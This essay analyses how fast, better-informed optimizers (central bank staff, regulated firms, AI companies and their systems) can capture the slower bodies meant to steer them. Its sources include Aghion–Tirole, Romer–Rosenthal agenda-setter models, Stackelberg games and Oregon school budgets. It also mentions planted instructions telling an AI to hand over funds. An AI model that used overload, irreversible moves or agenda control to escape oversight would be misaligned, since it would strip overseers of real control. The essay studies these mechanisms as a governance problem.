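# Fast optimizing systems and the capture of the slow institutions that steer them

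## What does it mean for a fast system to capture the body that steers it?

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates in the United States. It has twelve members and schedules eight meetings a year, according to the Federal Reserve's *What is the FOMC and when does it meet?* The markets that carry its decisions into the economy move every second of the trading day. Between meetings, the committee therefore depends on traders at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who buy and sell securities at its direction, and on staff economists, who follow the data and prepare forecasts. In October 2026 the committee left its target rate at 3¾ to 4 percent. The chairman said more information would help it decide what to do next, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026). Much of that information will reach the members through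 the staff.

In many institutions, a slow body has the recognised right to set or change a goal, and a faster, better-informed party works out how to reach it. The slow body is the *steering body*, and the goal together with its limits is the *mandate*. The faster party is the *optimizer*, a person, firm, staff or machine that searches for the actions that score best on the goal. The worry is that the optimizer can in effect choose the goal while the steering body only approves it.

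Suppose a legislature tells a central bank to hold inflation at 2 percent, and the bank lets it run at 3 because high interest rates make the bank unpopular. If the legislators still want 2 percent, this is *drift*, in which the optimizer's conduct departs from its goal while the steering body's judgement stays intact. The legislators can summon the governor or rewrite the law. Suppose instead that after ten years of reading the bank's reports, the legislators believe 3 percent was right all along, though independent economists would have persuaded them otherwise. This is *capture*, a lasting shift in the steering body's decisions toward the optimizer's interest and away from what the body would choose with independent information. Capture is harder to fix than drift because the people who should correct the error no longer recognize it.

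A missed target on its own is weak evidence of either. By October 2026, inflation in the United States had been above the committee's objective for close to six years, and the chairman was still calling it too high. Energy prices and bad luck can cause this even when a central bank is trying to meet its target.

Influence alone is also weak evidence of capture. Optimizers are supposed to change their steering bodies' minds, which is a large part of why those bodies employ experts. Persuasion is legitimate when the body changes its view for reasons it would still endorse if it had independent information. If the staff's new forecast changes the committee's view, and a competent outsider with the same data would have changed it the same way, the staff have not captured the committee. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about companies and regulators in *How Do AI Companies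 "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, arguing that some industry participation is inevitable and some is desirable because it gives regulators technical knowledge they lack.

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and that industry influence produced through some particular mechanism. The "public interest" condition is hard to apply because people disagree about what AI regulation is for, so Wei and colleagues decline to settle which AI policies would count as captured. Testing a policy against the steering body's own informed judgement avoids some of that dispute, but somebody then has to work out what the body would have decided with information it never had.

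### Why separate ends from means at all

Designers split the job of running things between experts and the legitimate body because either one alone can do it badly. *Futarchy*, a short manifesto by the economist Robin Hanson, argues against putting experts in power because they might do what is good for themselves and would soon stop being the relevant experts. Leaving everything to the legitimate body is no better if it meets rarely and knows little.

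The standard distinction between control over goals and control over means comes from central banking. Debelle and Fischer (1994), in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, distinguished two kinds of independence. A bank with *goal independence* sets the final goals of monetary policy; it could decide, for example, that stable prices matter less than stable output. A bank with *instrument independence* chooses how to pursue its goals, whoever set them. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand had only instrument independence, because a contract with the government spelled out its goals. A bank ordered to keep the money supply growing at a fixed rate would have neither. The Federal Reserve had instrument independence and a good deal of goal independence, because its mandate was vague.

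Debelle and Fischer wanted central banks to control their policy instruments but not set their own goals. Bringing inflation down usually reduces output and employment, and how much of that loss to accept is a choice about values. They suspected that independent central bankers lean too far toward fighting inflation. Their evidence included Germany, whose central bank, the Bundesbank, was famous for its independence. In the disinflation of the early 1980s, Germany lost about 3.6 percent of GDP for each percentage point it took off inflation, compared with about 1.8 percent in the United States. If the Bundesbank's reputation had reduced these losses, Germany should have lost less than the United States.

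That comparison covers only a handful of recessions. Debelle and Fischer also ran regressions across 17 industrialised countries, in which inflation tended to be lower where the law gave the central bank a monetary stability goal and left it free to choose its instruments. This sample is also small, and as they point out, aversion to inflation may lead a country both to write such laws and to keep inflation low. The case rests more on the argument about values than on the data.

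Hanson (2000), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, took the same split much further by proposing a form of government called *futarchy*. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and oversee its calculation after the fact, while betting markets would choose the policies. For each proposal, traders would buy and sell an asset whose payout depends on measured welfare, and all trades would be void unless the proposal passed. The asset's price estimates welfare under the new policy, written E[W|N]. A parallel market estimates welfare under the status quo, E[W|Q]. If traders put the first at 0.62 and the second at 0.58, and the gap is clear and persistent, the proposal becomes law.

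In one of Hanson's examples, markets would replace the interest-rate committee. The government publishes a formula for good outcomes, perhaps growth minus unemployment minus inflation over the next forty quarters, with a penalty for sudden changes. Each week three markets estimate the formula's value if rates rise, fall or stay the same, and the highest estimate determines which of the three happens. Officials who disagree with the market have to persuade the traders.

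In February 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed making AI models subordinate to human judgement in his essay *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*. People would supply a small amount of careful judgement, and competing models would extend it to far more decisions than people could make themselves. For example, a human jury might answer a sample of the questions while the models answer all of them, and a fixed rule would favour the models whose answers best match the jury's.

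Buterin does not think an AI should simply be put in charge of funds. In a September 2025 post quoted in ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* (2025), he warned that people would plant instructions to hand over all the money wherever the AI might read them. This is a worry about outsiders fooling the AI, which is separate from whether the AI could capture the body that steers it.

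### Can the ends be kept out of reach?

All three designs need the choice of ends to be insulated from the work on means. Hanson is the most open about this. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that he would change how democracy gathers information "but leave the value part alone". The rules in his paper bar markets from approving proposals that substantially change how welfare is measured, and he is wary of letting markets alter the political process that defines it. Without such rules, traders would approve a policy that raised the welfare figure by distorting the measurement, even if none of them wanted a corrupt measure, because they would expect the figure to rise.

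The reverse can also happen. Representatives who want a certain road could write it into the definition of welfare, and the markets would then favor building it. Hanson would have courts strike out such terms, and he thinks that at worst the system would revert to something like ordinary democracy.

His position on speed is more awkward. He thinks the democratic part could be slower and less expert than today's legislatures, because values change more slowly than beliefs about consequences. But he also sees that representatives might be too slow to fix a badly written definition of welfare before the markets had acted on it. His remedy is a second market with a veto, in which traders bet on welfare as representatives will define it a year later. This would catch some mistakes. It would also pay traders to predict what the representatives will come to want, which would give any trader who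 could influence the representatives a reason to do so.

Central banks are a more familiar example of this insulation weakening. Congress gave the Federal Reserve a mandate of maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but set no numerical targets. The bank first set a numerical inflation goal, 2 percent, in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Reserve's Revised Monetary Policy Strategy Statement* (2020). The Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026) still presents that figure as the committee's own judgement of what best fits the statute. So the body that is supposed to choose the means has also defined part of the end. It did this without persuading Congress to give anything up, because the statute left the number open.

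Even a legislature that wanted to specify the central bank's goals completely would need to know how many jobs would be lost by lowering inflation by a point. It is hard to see how anyone could choose sensibly between two goals without an estimate of the trade-off, and many of the people who make these estimates work for the central bank that the legislature is trying to steer.

A central bank's tools can also change what is at stake. In 2017 Guy Debelle, then deputy governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia, defended the 1994 split in *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect* but listed the strains on it. Central banks that had cut interest rates to around zero had begun buying assets on a large scale, which starts to resemble government budget policy. If those purchases work by raising house and share prices, they may redistribute wealth more than ordinary rate changes do. Central banks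 had also acquired a poorly defined goal of financial stability, and Debelle asked who should define it.

He still thought the split had held up, and he had a decent example. From mid-2010 to mid-2012, British inflation stayed above the target the finance minister had set for the Bank of England. The government did not raise the target to match, and the public still expected inflation to come back down. This is one episode, recounted by a central banker, and Debelle concedes that the wider case for independence rests mostly on assertion because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. But it shows that a goal can stay fixed for two years while the means fail to achieve it. The insulation seems to hold to a degree, under some conditions, and those conditions need explaining.

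### Who steers whom

Four settings supply most of the evidence.

| Setting | Steering body | Optimizer | Other layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank | Rate-setting committee | Staff and trading desk | A legislature above the committee |
| Regulation | Regulatory agency | Regulated firms | A legislature above the agency |
| Social media platform | Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram | Automated ranking and moderation systems below Meta |
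| AI | Human committees inside and outside AI companies | AI companies and their AI systems | The company sits in the middle |

The last column causes a lot of confusion because the same institution can be a steering body in one relationship and an optimizer in another. The Federal Open Market Committee steers its staff, but it is also an optimizer that Congress steers. Similarly, an AI company steers the models it trains and is an optimizer to the government that regulates it. "The central bank has been captured" could therefore mean that the staff run the committee, or that the bank runs the legislature's monetary policy, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

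The fit is also looser in some rows. A central bank's staff get their goal from above, whereas a firm already has its own goal, profit, and the regulator mostly adds limits. The Oversight Board is an even odder case because its control is partial. It can overrule Meta on particular posts but can only advise on general policy.

### Judging an alleged capture

Anyone who claims capture should specify whose interest the decisions moved toward, compared with what alternative, and through which channel.

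It can be hard to tell whose interest an institution has moved toward. A company may want weak rules or strict ones that keep out competitors, and Wei and colleagues count both as possible outcomes of capture. The Federal Reserve chose its own 2 percent inflation target, but critics can use a published target against it, so it is not clear that the choice served the bank's interest. An AI system's "interest" can just mean whatever scores higher on the goal it pursues, whether or not the system wants anything. The developer's commercial interest is separate, and a committee could move toward either one.

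To judge whether a steering body has been captured, its decisions should be compared with those it would have made on independent information, not with a world free of influence or with the policy the critic prefers. Most accusations of capture are weakest on this comparison, which is why scholars of regulation set a demanding standard of proof. Counting how often the steering body says no is not enough. Debelle and Fischer describe a model by the economist Susanne Lohmann in which the government can overrule the central bank at a cost. In equilibrium it never does, because the bank anticipates the threat and adjusts its policy. Similarly, a committee that approves everything might be captured, or the optimizer might be avoiding proposals the committee would reject.

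The remedy for capture depends on the channel. Disclosure rules might help against lobbying, but they do little for a regulator whose only data come from the firm. Wei and colleagues list fifteen channels, from campaign donations and jobs for former officials to shared social circles. In their interviews with 17 AI policy experts, 15 named agenda-setting as a channel the industry uses, 13 named direct advocacy, and 9 named the selective control of information. Agenda-setting here means steering which problems people discuss, which is broader than the power of an *agenda setter* who decides what a committee votes on and in what order. Speed is not among the fifteen channels, and the closest are information overload, where industry sends regulators more than they can process, and procedural obstruction, which slows regulators further.

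## Does being faster give the lower layer control?

Speed alone does not give the lower layer control. Engineers routinely run a fast controller underneath a slow one, and they want the fast one to be much faster.

Forsman and Skogestad (2025), in *Cascade control*, describe a tank whose liquid level has to stay steady while the pressure in the feed pipe keeps changing. An outer controller measures the level and sends a target flow to an inner controller, which moves the valve. That target is the inner controller's *set point*. When the pressure drops, the inner controller can restore the flow before the level changes much.

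This works only if the inner loop is much faster than the outer one. Teaching slides from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, recommend making it at least four times as fast, and *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024) puts the minimum at five times. In one of Forsman and Skogestad's examples, somebody had tried to make the outer loop, which is the upper layer, faster than the inner one. As a result, each disturbance passed back and forth between the two controllers, and the system came close to instability.

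According to Skogestad's *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (2023), essentially all large control systems have separate layers connected by set points. The bottom layer can safely be very fast because it cannot choose its own set point. It still has some influence, because the controller above it responds to the level it produces. But that controller measures the level with its own gauge and gets its target from elsewhere.

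Institutions often don't separate measurement from action. In the Apollo missions, an example used in *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024), Guidance planned the trajectory, Control applied the forces needed to follow it, and a separate function, Navigation, estimated where the spacecraft was. In a central bank or a company, by contrast, the people who carry out a policy often also report on how it is going.

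The comparison with engineering is also weak because a capable optimizer is fast and does much of the complicated reasoning. In Matni and colleagues' scheme, the slow top layer does that reasoning, while the fast bottom layer is simple and rigid. The upper layer plans with a simplified picture of the lower one, and the plan fails if it requires more than the lower layer can deliver. *Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems* (2025) offers a mathematical method for passing the lower layer's limits up to the planner. But a government department, unlike a valve, may have a reason to misreport its limits, and might well understate how much it could cut.

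Dependence on the lower layer can be a problem even when nobody has a motive to mislead. Forsman and Skogestad point out that once the level controller works through the flow controller, a broken flow sensor leaves the operator unable to control the level at all.

### Why the slower side can lead

In game theory, slowness can even be an advantage. In a *Stackelberg game*, one player, the *leader*, commits to an action first, and the other, the *follower*, sees it and adapts. The leader can therefore choose with the follower's reaction in mind. If the leader makes the best such choice, the result is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*.

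Most earlier work on algorithms that people try to game fixed the order of moves. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, let both sides keep learning and found that the relative frequency of their updates decides who leads. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers write whatever gets past it, so the filter's owner leads and the spammers follow. If the owner instead retrains the filter every couple of hours while the spammers change their emails once a week, getting past the current filter is not much use to the spammers. They do better to send emails that will push the retrained filter in a direction that suits them, so they lead.

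The faster side has time to settle on its best response between any two moves by the slower side. The slower side can therefore predict that response and plan around it. Zrnic and colleagues' proof assumes a wide gap in speed and players who learn competently. *Nested Extremum Seeking Converges to Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2026) gets a similar result for players who adjust their choices through small experiments, with the slowest to adapt acting as leader.

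Zrnic and colleagues cite research by Möhlmann and Zalmanson on ride-hailing drivers who log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to detect a shortage and raise fares, and then log back on. The trick works because the algorithm reacts almost instantly.

Leading is not always an advantage. In another of Zrnic and colleagues' examples, a decision-maker uses linear regression to predict an outcome, and agents can alter their data, up to some budget, to raise their predicted score. By their formulas, with a budget of 2 and a true effect of size 1, both sides do better if the agents lead. The decision-maker's avoidable loss falls from 0.4 to 0.25, and the agents' gain rises from 0.4 to 0.5. When they lead, the agents know that heavy manipulation would make the decision-maker discount their data, so they stop at 1 instead of using the whole budget. With a budget of 1 or less, the order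 makes no difference.

In a game where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, moving second is never worse than moving first. A tax authority that had to announce a year ahead which firms it would audit would be moving first, and it would probably catch very few cheats.

A committee that meets eight times a year is well placed to lead a staff that adapts every day, but only if it can predict how the staff will respond. *Responding to Promises* (2024) explains that a leader who cannot estimate the follower's best response cannot work out what to commit to. Leaders usually try to learn that response through repeated play, but a follower may not give its best response to a leader who keeps changing strategy. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025), however, shows that a leader can gain by learning about a fully strategic follower, and that the gain does not come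 only from the power to commit. Both results concern stylised games, and a committee that cannot follow what a much more capable optimizer is doing might never learn enough to use its position.

### Rules that are hard to change

Slowness can also help a steering body keep its commitments. Kydland and Prescott argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that choosing the best policy each time can produce worse results than following a fixed rule, even when policymakers know exactly what their actions will do.

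Suppose a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, but would protect any houses already there. People expect this, so they build, and the government then pays for dams and levees. Each decision looks sensible at the time, yet a law against building would have served the government better. Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*, because the plan that was best in advance is no longer the best action when the time comes.

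Kydland and Prescott's main example is inflation. In their model, unemployment is

u = λ(xᵉ − x) + u*

where x is actual inflation, xᵉ is the inflation people expect, u* is the natural rate of unemployment and λ is a positive constant. Unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. If they expect none, a central bank that decides case by case will be tempted to create a little. People anticipate this and raise their expectations, which removes the surprise. Inflation settles where it is already so high that the bank no longer wants to add to it. Unemployment is back at its natural rate, and the country has put up with inflation for nothing.

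Nobody has captured the central bank in this story. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that the result is surprising because it can arise even when all households have identical tastes.

Kydland and Prescott also give a reason not to rely too heavily on the comparison with a water tank. People, unlike liquid in a tank, change their behaviour because they expect the controller's next move. To see how much this matters, they simulated policymakers adjusting a tax credit for investment. The policymakers estimated how firms behaved, chose the best credit on that basis, found that firms had changed their behaviour in response, and started again. In one run, performance improved for two rounds and then deteriorated. The process settled on a policy clearly worse than leaving the credit alone, by roughly the equivalent of the economy being 10 percent off its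 targets on average. In another run, the swings grew with every round. Because Kydland and Prescott chose the parameters, the simulations show that constant readjustment can do harm but provide little evidence of how often it does.

Their remedy was simple rules that are hard and slow to change except in emergencies. For example, Congress might pass monetary and fiscal policy rules that take effect only after two years. The drawback is that a bad rule also lasts longer.

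A slow procedure is not enough if the body can quietly ignore its own rule. *Stackelberg games with the third party* (2024) models a leader who announces a strategy and would then profit by secretly departing from it. It adds a third party who reduces the leader's later payoff after any such departure, and derives the condition under which this penalty makes the commitment credible.

The flood plain also suggests how a fast lower layer could take the lead. The householders win because they build before the government acts, and houses are expensive to remove. If an optimizer does something similarly hard to undo between meetings, it has committed first and the steering body has to adapt. Its position is stronger still if the *reversion point*, the outcome when the body rejects a proposal or does nothing, leaves its action in place. Speed gives the optimizer the opportunity to commit first,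 but easily reversed changes don't commit it to anything, however many it makes between meetings.

### Approving what nobody has time to check

The better argument that speed gives control is about attention. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. Someone can have formal authority without real authority if a subordinate knows more.

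In their model, a principal and an agent choose among several projects that look alike until someone investigates. Some are bad enough that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. Each side can work to find out what the projects are worth. If the principal finds out, she picks her favourite. If only the agent finds out, he recommends his own favourite, and she approves it because on average it is better for her than doing nothing. If neither finds out, they do nothing.

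Call the principal's chance of finding out p and the agent's q. Let α be the share of her best possible profit that she gets, on average, from the agent's favourite project. Before she counts the cost of her effort, she can expect this share of her best possible profit:

p + (1 − p)qα

The agent has real authority with probability (1 − p)q. Suppose q is 0.9 and α is 0.6. When p is 0.8, the agent effectively decides 18 percent of the time and the principal gets about 91 percent of her best profit. When p falls to 0.2, he decides 72 percent of the time and she gets about 63 percent. Her formal authority is the same in both cases, since she can overrule any proposal.

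Overload is one thing that lowers p. Aghion and Tirole consider a principal with m subordinates who finds each extra bit of checking harder than the last. If the subordinates' behaviour stays fixed, her best total amount of checking does not depend on m, so doubling m halves her chance of being informed about each one. Her chance falls further when subordinates respond, because those who expect less interference investigate more, which makes it more tempting for her to rely on them.

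Their model gives each subordinate one task, but a single optimizer that sends four times as many proposals between reviews should have much the same effect as four subordinates. That would be enough to lower p from 0.8 to 0.2. Speed could therefore transfer control without anyone changing the rules. The same calculation applies to people who review AI work.

Deadlines have a similar effect. In another version of the model, the principal can investigate only after the agent has made a proposal, and each day of delay reduces profit. The shorter the project's useful life, the less thoroughly she investigates, and if she trusts the agent enough, she approves without looking. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who get involved only once the thesis is finished and then usually have to accept it.

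The agent can also make checking easier or harder. Suppose he has information that would make investigating easier for the principal. If he shares it, she will more often know enough to choose her own favourite project, which gives him a fraction of his best possible benefit. In the model, he gains from sharing only if that fraction is larger than q, his chance of finding his own favourite. This is discouraging when the optimizer is very capable, because its q is high and it has more to lose from a well-informed principal.

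Adding people to the steering body may not help. If several equal partners share the profit, each gains less from investigating and can hope that another will do it. Aghion and Tirole find that adding partners can reduce the total amount of checking, although it has the opposite effect when the effort required rises very steeply as each person checks more.

Approving proposals without investigating them can still be reasonable. A principal who is too busy to interfere encourages her agents to take initiative, and Aghion and Tirole show that, in their model, an organisation of the best size is always somewhat overloaded. This result depends on the agent's proposals being acceptable on average. If some proposals could do serious damage, a principal who has not investigated can withhold approval until the agent provides evidence, which she can verify, that rules the damage out. It is less certain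 how well the theory describes real organisations. Aghion and Tirole concede that systematic evidence about real authority is harder to find than personal experience of it.

### How far can dependence move a steering body?

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal always knows what she wants, so she would start overruling bad proposals again if she had a free week. Capture can be more severe if the steering body's idea of what it wants also changes from one review to the next. The following example was invented for this report and is not based on a published model.

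Put the body's position on a line, with 0 marking its own values, where it would stand if it had independent information. Let e(k) be its displacement from 0 after review k. At each review the optimizer's report asks the body to move a distance b beyond where it now stands. The body puts weight c on the report and weight 1 − c on its own independent judgement, which always points to 0. Its new displacement is therefore c(e(k) + b) + (1 − c)·0, or

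e(k+1) = c·e(k) + c·b

Start at e(0) = 0. The displacement stops growing when e = ce + cb, which gives a limit of cb/(1 − c). With b = 1, the results are:

| Weight on the report, c | After 1 review | After 5 reviews | After 20 reviews | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 3.69 | 7.91 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 4.85 | 18.03 | 99 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 20 | None |

If b and c stay the same, more frequent reviews bring the body to its limit sooner but don't change the limit. With c = 0.9, the displacement passes halfway at the seventh review, which takes seven years if reviews are annual and seven months if they are monthly. The limit depends on c. Raising c from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the limit from 1 to 9, and raising it to 0.95 moves the limit to 19, so a small loss of independent judgement matters more when little is left. That small remainder is also hard to see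 in the record, because after 20 reviews a body that gives its own judgement a weight of 1 percent has moved almost as far as one that gives it none.

Speed can still do harm by raising c, because a body with too many reports to check will probably put more weight on each one. This is another form of the overload that Aghion and Tirole describe.

The model counts every movement as error, although some reports should change people's minds. Its weights never change, so the body cannot grow suspicious after a long run of requests in the same direction, and there is no rival adviser pulling the other way. The model also assumes that the optimizer always recommends one more step. An optimizer with a fixed target at distance d would recommend d every time, so the body would move to cd at the first review and stay there.

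The weakest assumption is that the body's independent judgement stays at 0. Members of a real committee may well start from their last decision. The new displacement is then c(e(k) + b) + (1 − c)e(k), which simplifies to e(k) + cb. The body moves by cb at every review, so its displacement grows without limit however small c is, and a body that meets twice as often moves twice as fast.

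## How far can whoever writes the agenda move a committee?

A committee with plenty of time and perfect information can still lose control if somebody else decides what it votes on. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much such an agenda setter can gain from voters who can only accept or reject a proposal. They had in mind local public spending, where a school superintendent, for example, proposes a budget to the district's voters. If the voters reject it, spending goes to the reversion point, a level that the law has fixed in advance and that may be zero.

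Take a voter whose ideal budget is m, and who minds overspending exactly as much as underspending. The reversion point is q, somewhere below m. If she votes no, she ends up m − q short of her ideal. She will therefore put up with a budget E above her ideal as long as it overshoots by no more than that:

E − m ≤ m − q

which rearranges to

E ≤ 2m − q

A setter who knows her preferences and wants as much money as possible will ask for exactly 2m − q. If her ideal is 100, the results are:

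| Reversion point, q | Largest budget she accepts | Excess over her ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 60 | 140 | 40 |
| 90 | 110 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |

If a no vote would leave the schools with nothing, a voter will approve twice the spending she wants. If it would cut only a tenth from her ideal budget, the agenda setter can get her to approve only slightly more than that ideal. If the budget that takes effect after a no vote is already above her ideal, she will refuse any increase, and the setter does best by keeping that budget.

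The same formula works for a committee whose members all have preferences of this shape, with m as the median member's ideal. Members who want more than the median member will also accept 2m − q, and together with the median member they form a majority. Romer and Rosenthal prove a more general result that doesn't need the symmetry. If the reversion point is below the median ideal and the tax system stays the same, lowering the reversion point can raise the approved budget but never reduce it.

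Nobody has misled this voter. She knows throughout that she wants 100 and would pick it over 200 if both were on the ballot. If the gap lasts, it fits the definition of capture, but giving her a research staff would not close it. The setter's power does not depend on speed either. A setter who proposes once a year has as much of it as one who proposes every day.

In an example from Romer and Rosenthal, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge, which it must demolish to build the new one. When the department controls the proposal, the worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend. If the old bridge is bad enough, they approve a new one that every one of them considers too expensive. In standard cost-benefit analysis, once a new bridge is worth building, its best size does not depend on how bad the old one was.

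Voters can therefore be better off when officials may levy some tax without asking them, because this lifts the reversion point above zero. Romer and Rosenthal drew a similar lesson for the US Congress, which was then considering whether to review federal programmes from a base of zero every five years. The reform was meant to cut waste, but they suspected it might strengthen agencies whose work no majority would stop, especially if the new reviews swamped the responsible committees.

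The harm the setter does also depends on what the setter wants. Romer and Rosenthal assume the setter wants the largest possible budget, and note that a superintendent may want this out of a sincere belief that schools matter. A setter whose ideal budget is 130 would propose 130 even if the voter would accept 200.

### School budgets in Oregon and New York

Oregon was a good place to test the theory. Each school district could levy a certain amount without a vote and needed the voters' approval for anything more. Romer and Rosenthal explain that this amount, the district's reversion point, depended on what the district had spent in 1916, increased by 6 percent a year. By the 1970s, some districts had a comfortable reversion point, while many others had one of zero. Because the superintendents of the 1970s hadn't chosen the 1916 figures, researchers could compare districts without worrying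 much that ambitious officials had picked their own reversion points.

*If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) found that taking the reversion point into account significantly improved predictions of district spending. The setter's threat was particularly strong where the reversion was too low to keep the schools open. The threat was real, because voters in a few districts rejected the proposed budget and the schools closed for several months.

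Ignorance made the voters' position worse. Many seem to have overlooked their district's state aid, so they thought a no vote would leave the schools poorer than it would. Under the formula, a voter with an ideal of 100 who believes the reversion is 40 when it is really 60 will accept up to 160 instead of 140.

The setters had imperfect knowledge of the voters. A setter who knew exactly what voters would accept, and who would turn out, should win every referendum narrowly at the first attempt. Of 111 Oregon districts that held budget elections in 1971, only 69 passed a budget on the first attempt. Another 25 passed one on the second, 13 on the third and 4 on the fourth. Some of these defeats may have been deliberate gambles, since a setter who is allowed several attempts can propose a large budget first and reduce it if it fails. Ladha and colleagues found support for the agenda-control model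 overall, but no sign that setters learned from losing.

The best evidence comes from a rule change in Oregon. In May 1987 the state's voters approved a "safety net" by 56 to 44 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon 1987 ballot measures*. A school district whose request failed could now go on levying the last amount its voters had approved. The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* (1987) reported that 19 districts fell back on the safety net after a run of defeats in August, and another 18 did so after elections in mid-September. The change mattered most to districts with no permanent tax base, which had to ask their voters for money every year. Two years later, 100 of the state's 303 districts still had no permanent tax base, according to Education Week (1989).

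Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter?*, used this change to test the theory again. Before 1987 the reversion point was often zero or very low. From 1987 through 1990 it was at least the previous year's spending in dollars. They found that this safety net sharply limited setters' ability to use the threat of the reversion to win approval for relatively large budgets. Since the rule changed across the whole state at once, other events in those years could explain part of the effect. But the effect is in the direction the theory predicts, and the earlier comparisons between districts also support the theory.

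The formula also suggests that a safety net can't reverse past increases. Suppose the voters' ideal budget is 100 and years of threats have pushed the actual budget up to 140. With a safety net, 140 becomes the reversion point. The setter can't push the budget any higher, but voters can't lower it by voting no. They have to wait for inflation to reduce its real value.

Results were less uniform across New York's school districts. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, studied 544 of them in the 1975–76 school year, when 142 failed to pass their budget at the first vote. Large districts behaved more like budget maximizers, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted. The researchers had expected officials who preferred large budgets to gather in large districts. They also warned that district size could reflect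 other factors, such as how much voters disagree with one another.

Oregon shows a similar pattern. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (Stevens and Mason, 1996) found that, among districts that held referendums between 1981 and 1986, large ones used low reversion points and the implied threat of closing schools to get more spending than voters wanted. But the power to make take-it-or-leave-it offers does not always lead to large budgets, since some of the officials who had it seem to have asked for roughly what their voters wanted.

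### Choosing the order of the votes

A school superintendent decides what goes on the ballot. Someone who controls the order of a series of votes can sometimes do even better.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are dividing $90 by majority vote, starting from $30 each, and Ann writes the agenda. She first proposes $45 each for herself and Ben and nothing for Cara. This passes 2–1. She then proposes $89 for herself, nothing for Ben and $1 for Cara, who votes yes because a dollar is better than nothing. Ann then closes the meeting, although Ben and Cara would both prefer the equal split they started with. When majorities approve every step but a majority also prefers the starting point to the final result, the options form a *majority cycle*.

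In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that such cycles can be extreme. His theorem concerns three or more voters choosing among options that vary along at least two dimensions, such as how much to spend and where to spend it. Each voter prefers options closer to his or her own ideal. Unless some option can at least tie with every other option, which is rare in two or more dimensions, a chain of majority votes leads from any starting point to any other, including outcomes that all the voters think are terrible.

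An agenda setter can exploit the theorem only under demanding conditions, though it is often taken to mean that setters are close to all-powerful. The setter has to know everyone's preferences, be able to add as many votes as the chain requires, and end the voting at the outcome the setter wants. The members have to vote for whichever option they prefer at each step, without thinking about what comes next. Majority voting also produces no cycle if the options lie on a single scale, such as an interest rate, and each member likes them less the further they are from that member's ideal. The median member's ideal then beats every other option in a head-to-head vote.

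But the way a setter divides up the questions can matter even without a cycle. Suppose a flying club with 100 members has to choose between small planes, large planes and a mixture:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Small | Mixed | Large |
| 35 | Large | Mixed | Small |
| 25 | Mixed | Small | Large |

The mixed fleet would beat the small planes by 60 to 40 and the large planes by 65 to 35. Suppose that on the first question, members vote for the side that includes their favourite. If that question is whether all the planes should be of one type, they say yes by 75 to 25, which eliminates the mixed fleet. Small planes then beat large ones by 65 to 35. If the first question is instead whether to buy any large planes, which also sounds like a sensible place to start, 60 members say yes, and the mixed fleet wins the next vote.

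Charles Plott and Michael Levine tried to influence a real club's vote by shaping its agenda, as they describe in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). They belonged to a large flying club that was about to choose the size and make-up of its fleet, and they had their own preferences about the planes. Earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly about those. The club was going to meet once and decide by majority vote. With so many fleets left, it had to break the decision into smaller questions, and whoever chose the questions could influence the answer without hiding anything.

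One meeting can't show what the club would have chosen with a different agenda. Plott and Levine concluded from their research that, within a range of circumstances, it appears possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. They did not yet know the limits of that range or the exact principles behind the agenda's influence.

### When members look ahead, amend or trade votes

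The most obvious defence is to think ahead. In the invented flying club, the 35 members who want large planes could foresee that voting for a single type would lead to small planes, their last choice. If they vote against a single type, the mixed fleet survives by 60 to 40 and goes on to win. Ben could likewise have saved his $30 by rejecting Ann's first offer.

How much strategic voting limits an agenda setter's power depends on the kind of agenda, according to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*. Earlier theorists concluded that it greatly reduces that power, but they had considered only *amendment agendas*, in which members vote on options in pairs and the winner of each vote faces the next option. Real legislatures, notably the US Congress, often use other kinds. When these are allowed, agendas have more influence over the outcome, even if everyone votes strategically. Strategic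 voting is also difficult, because members need to know the rest of the agenda and have a fair idea of how their colleagues will vote. Members of a busy committee may know neither.

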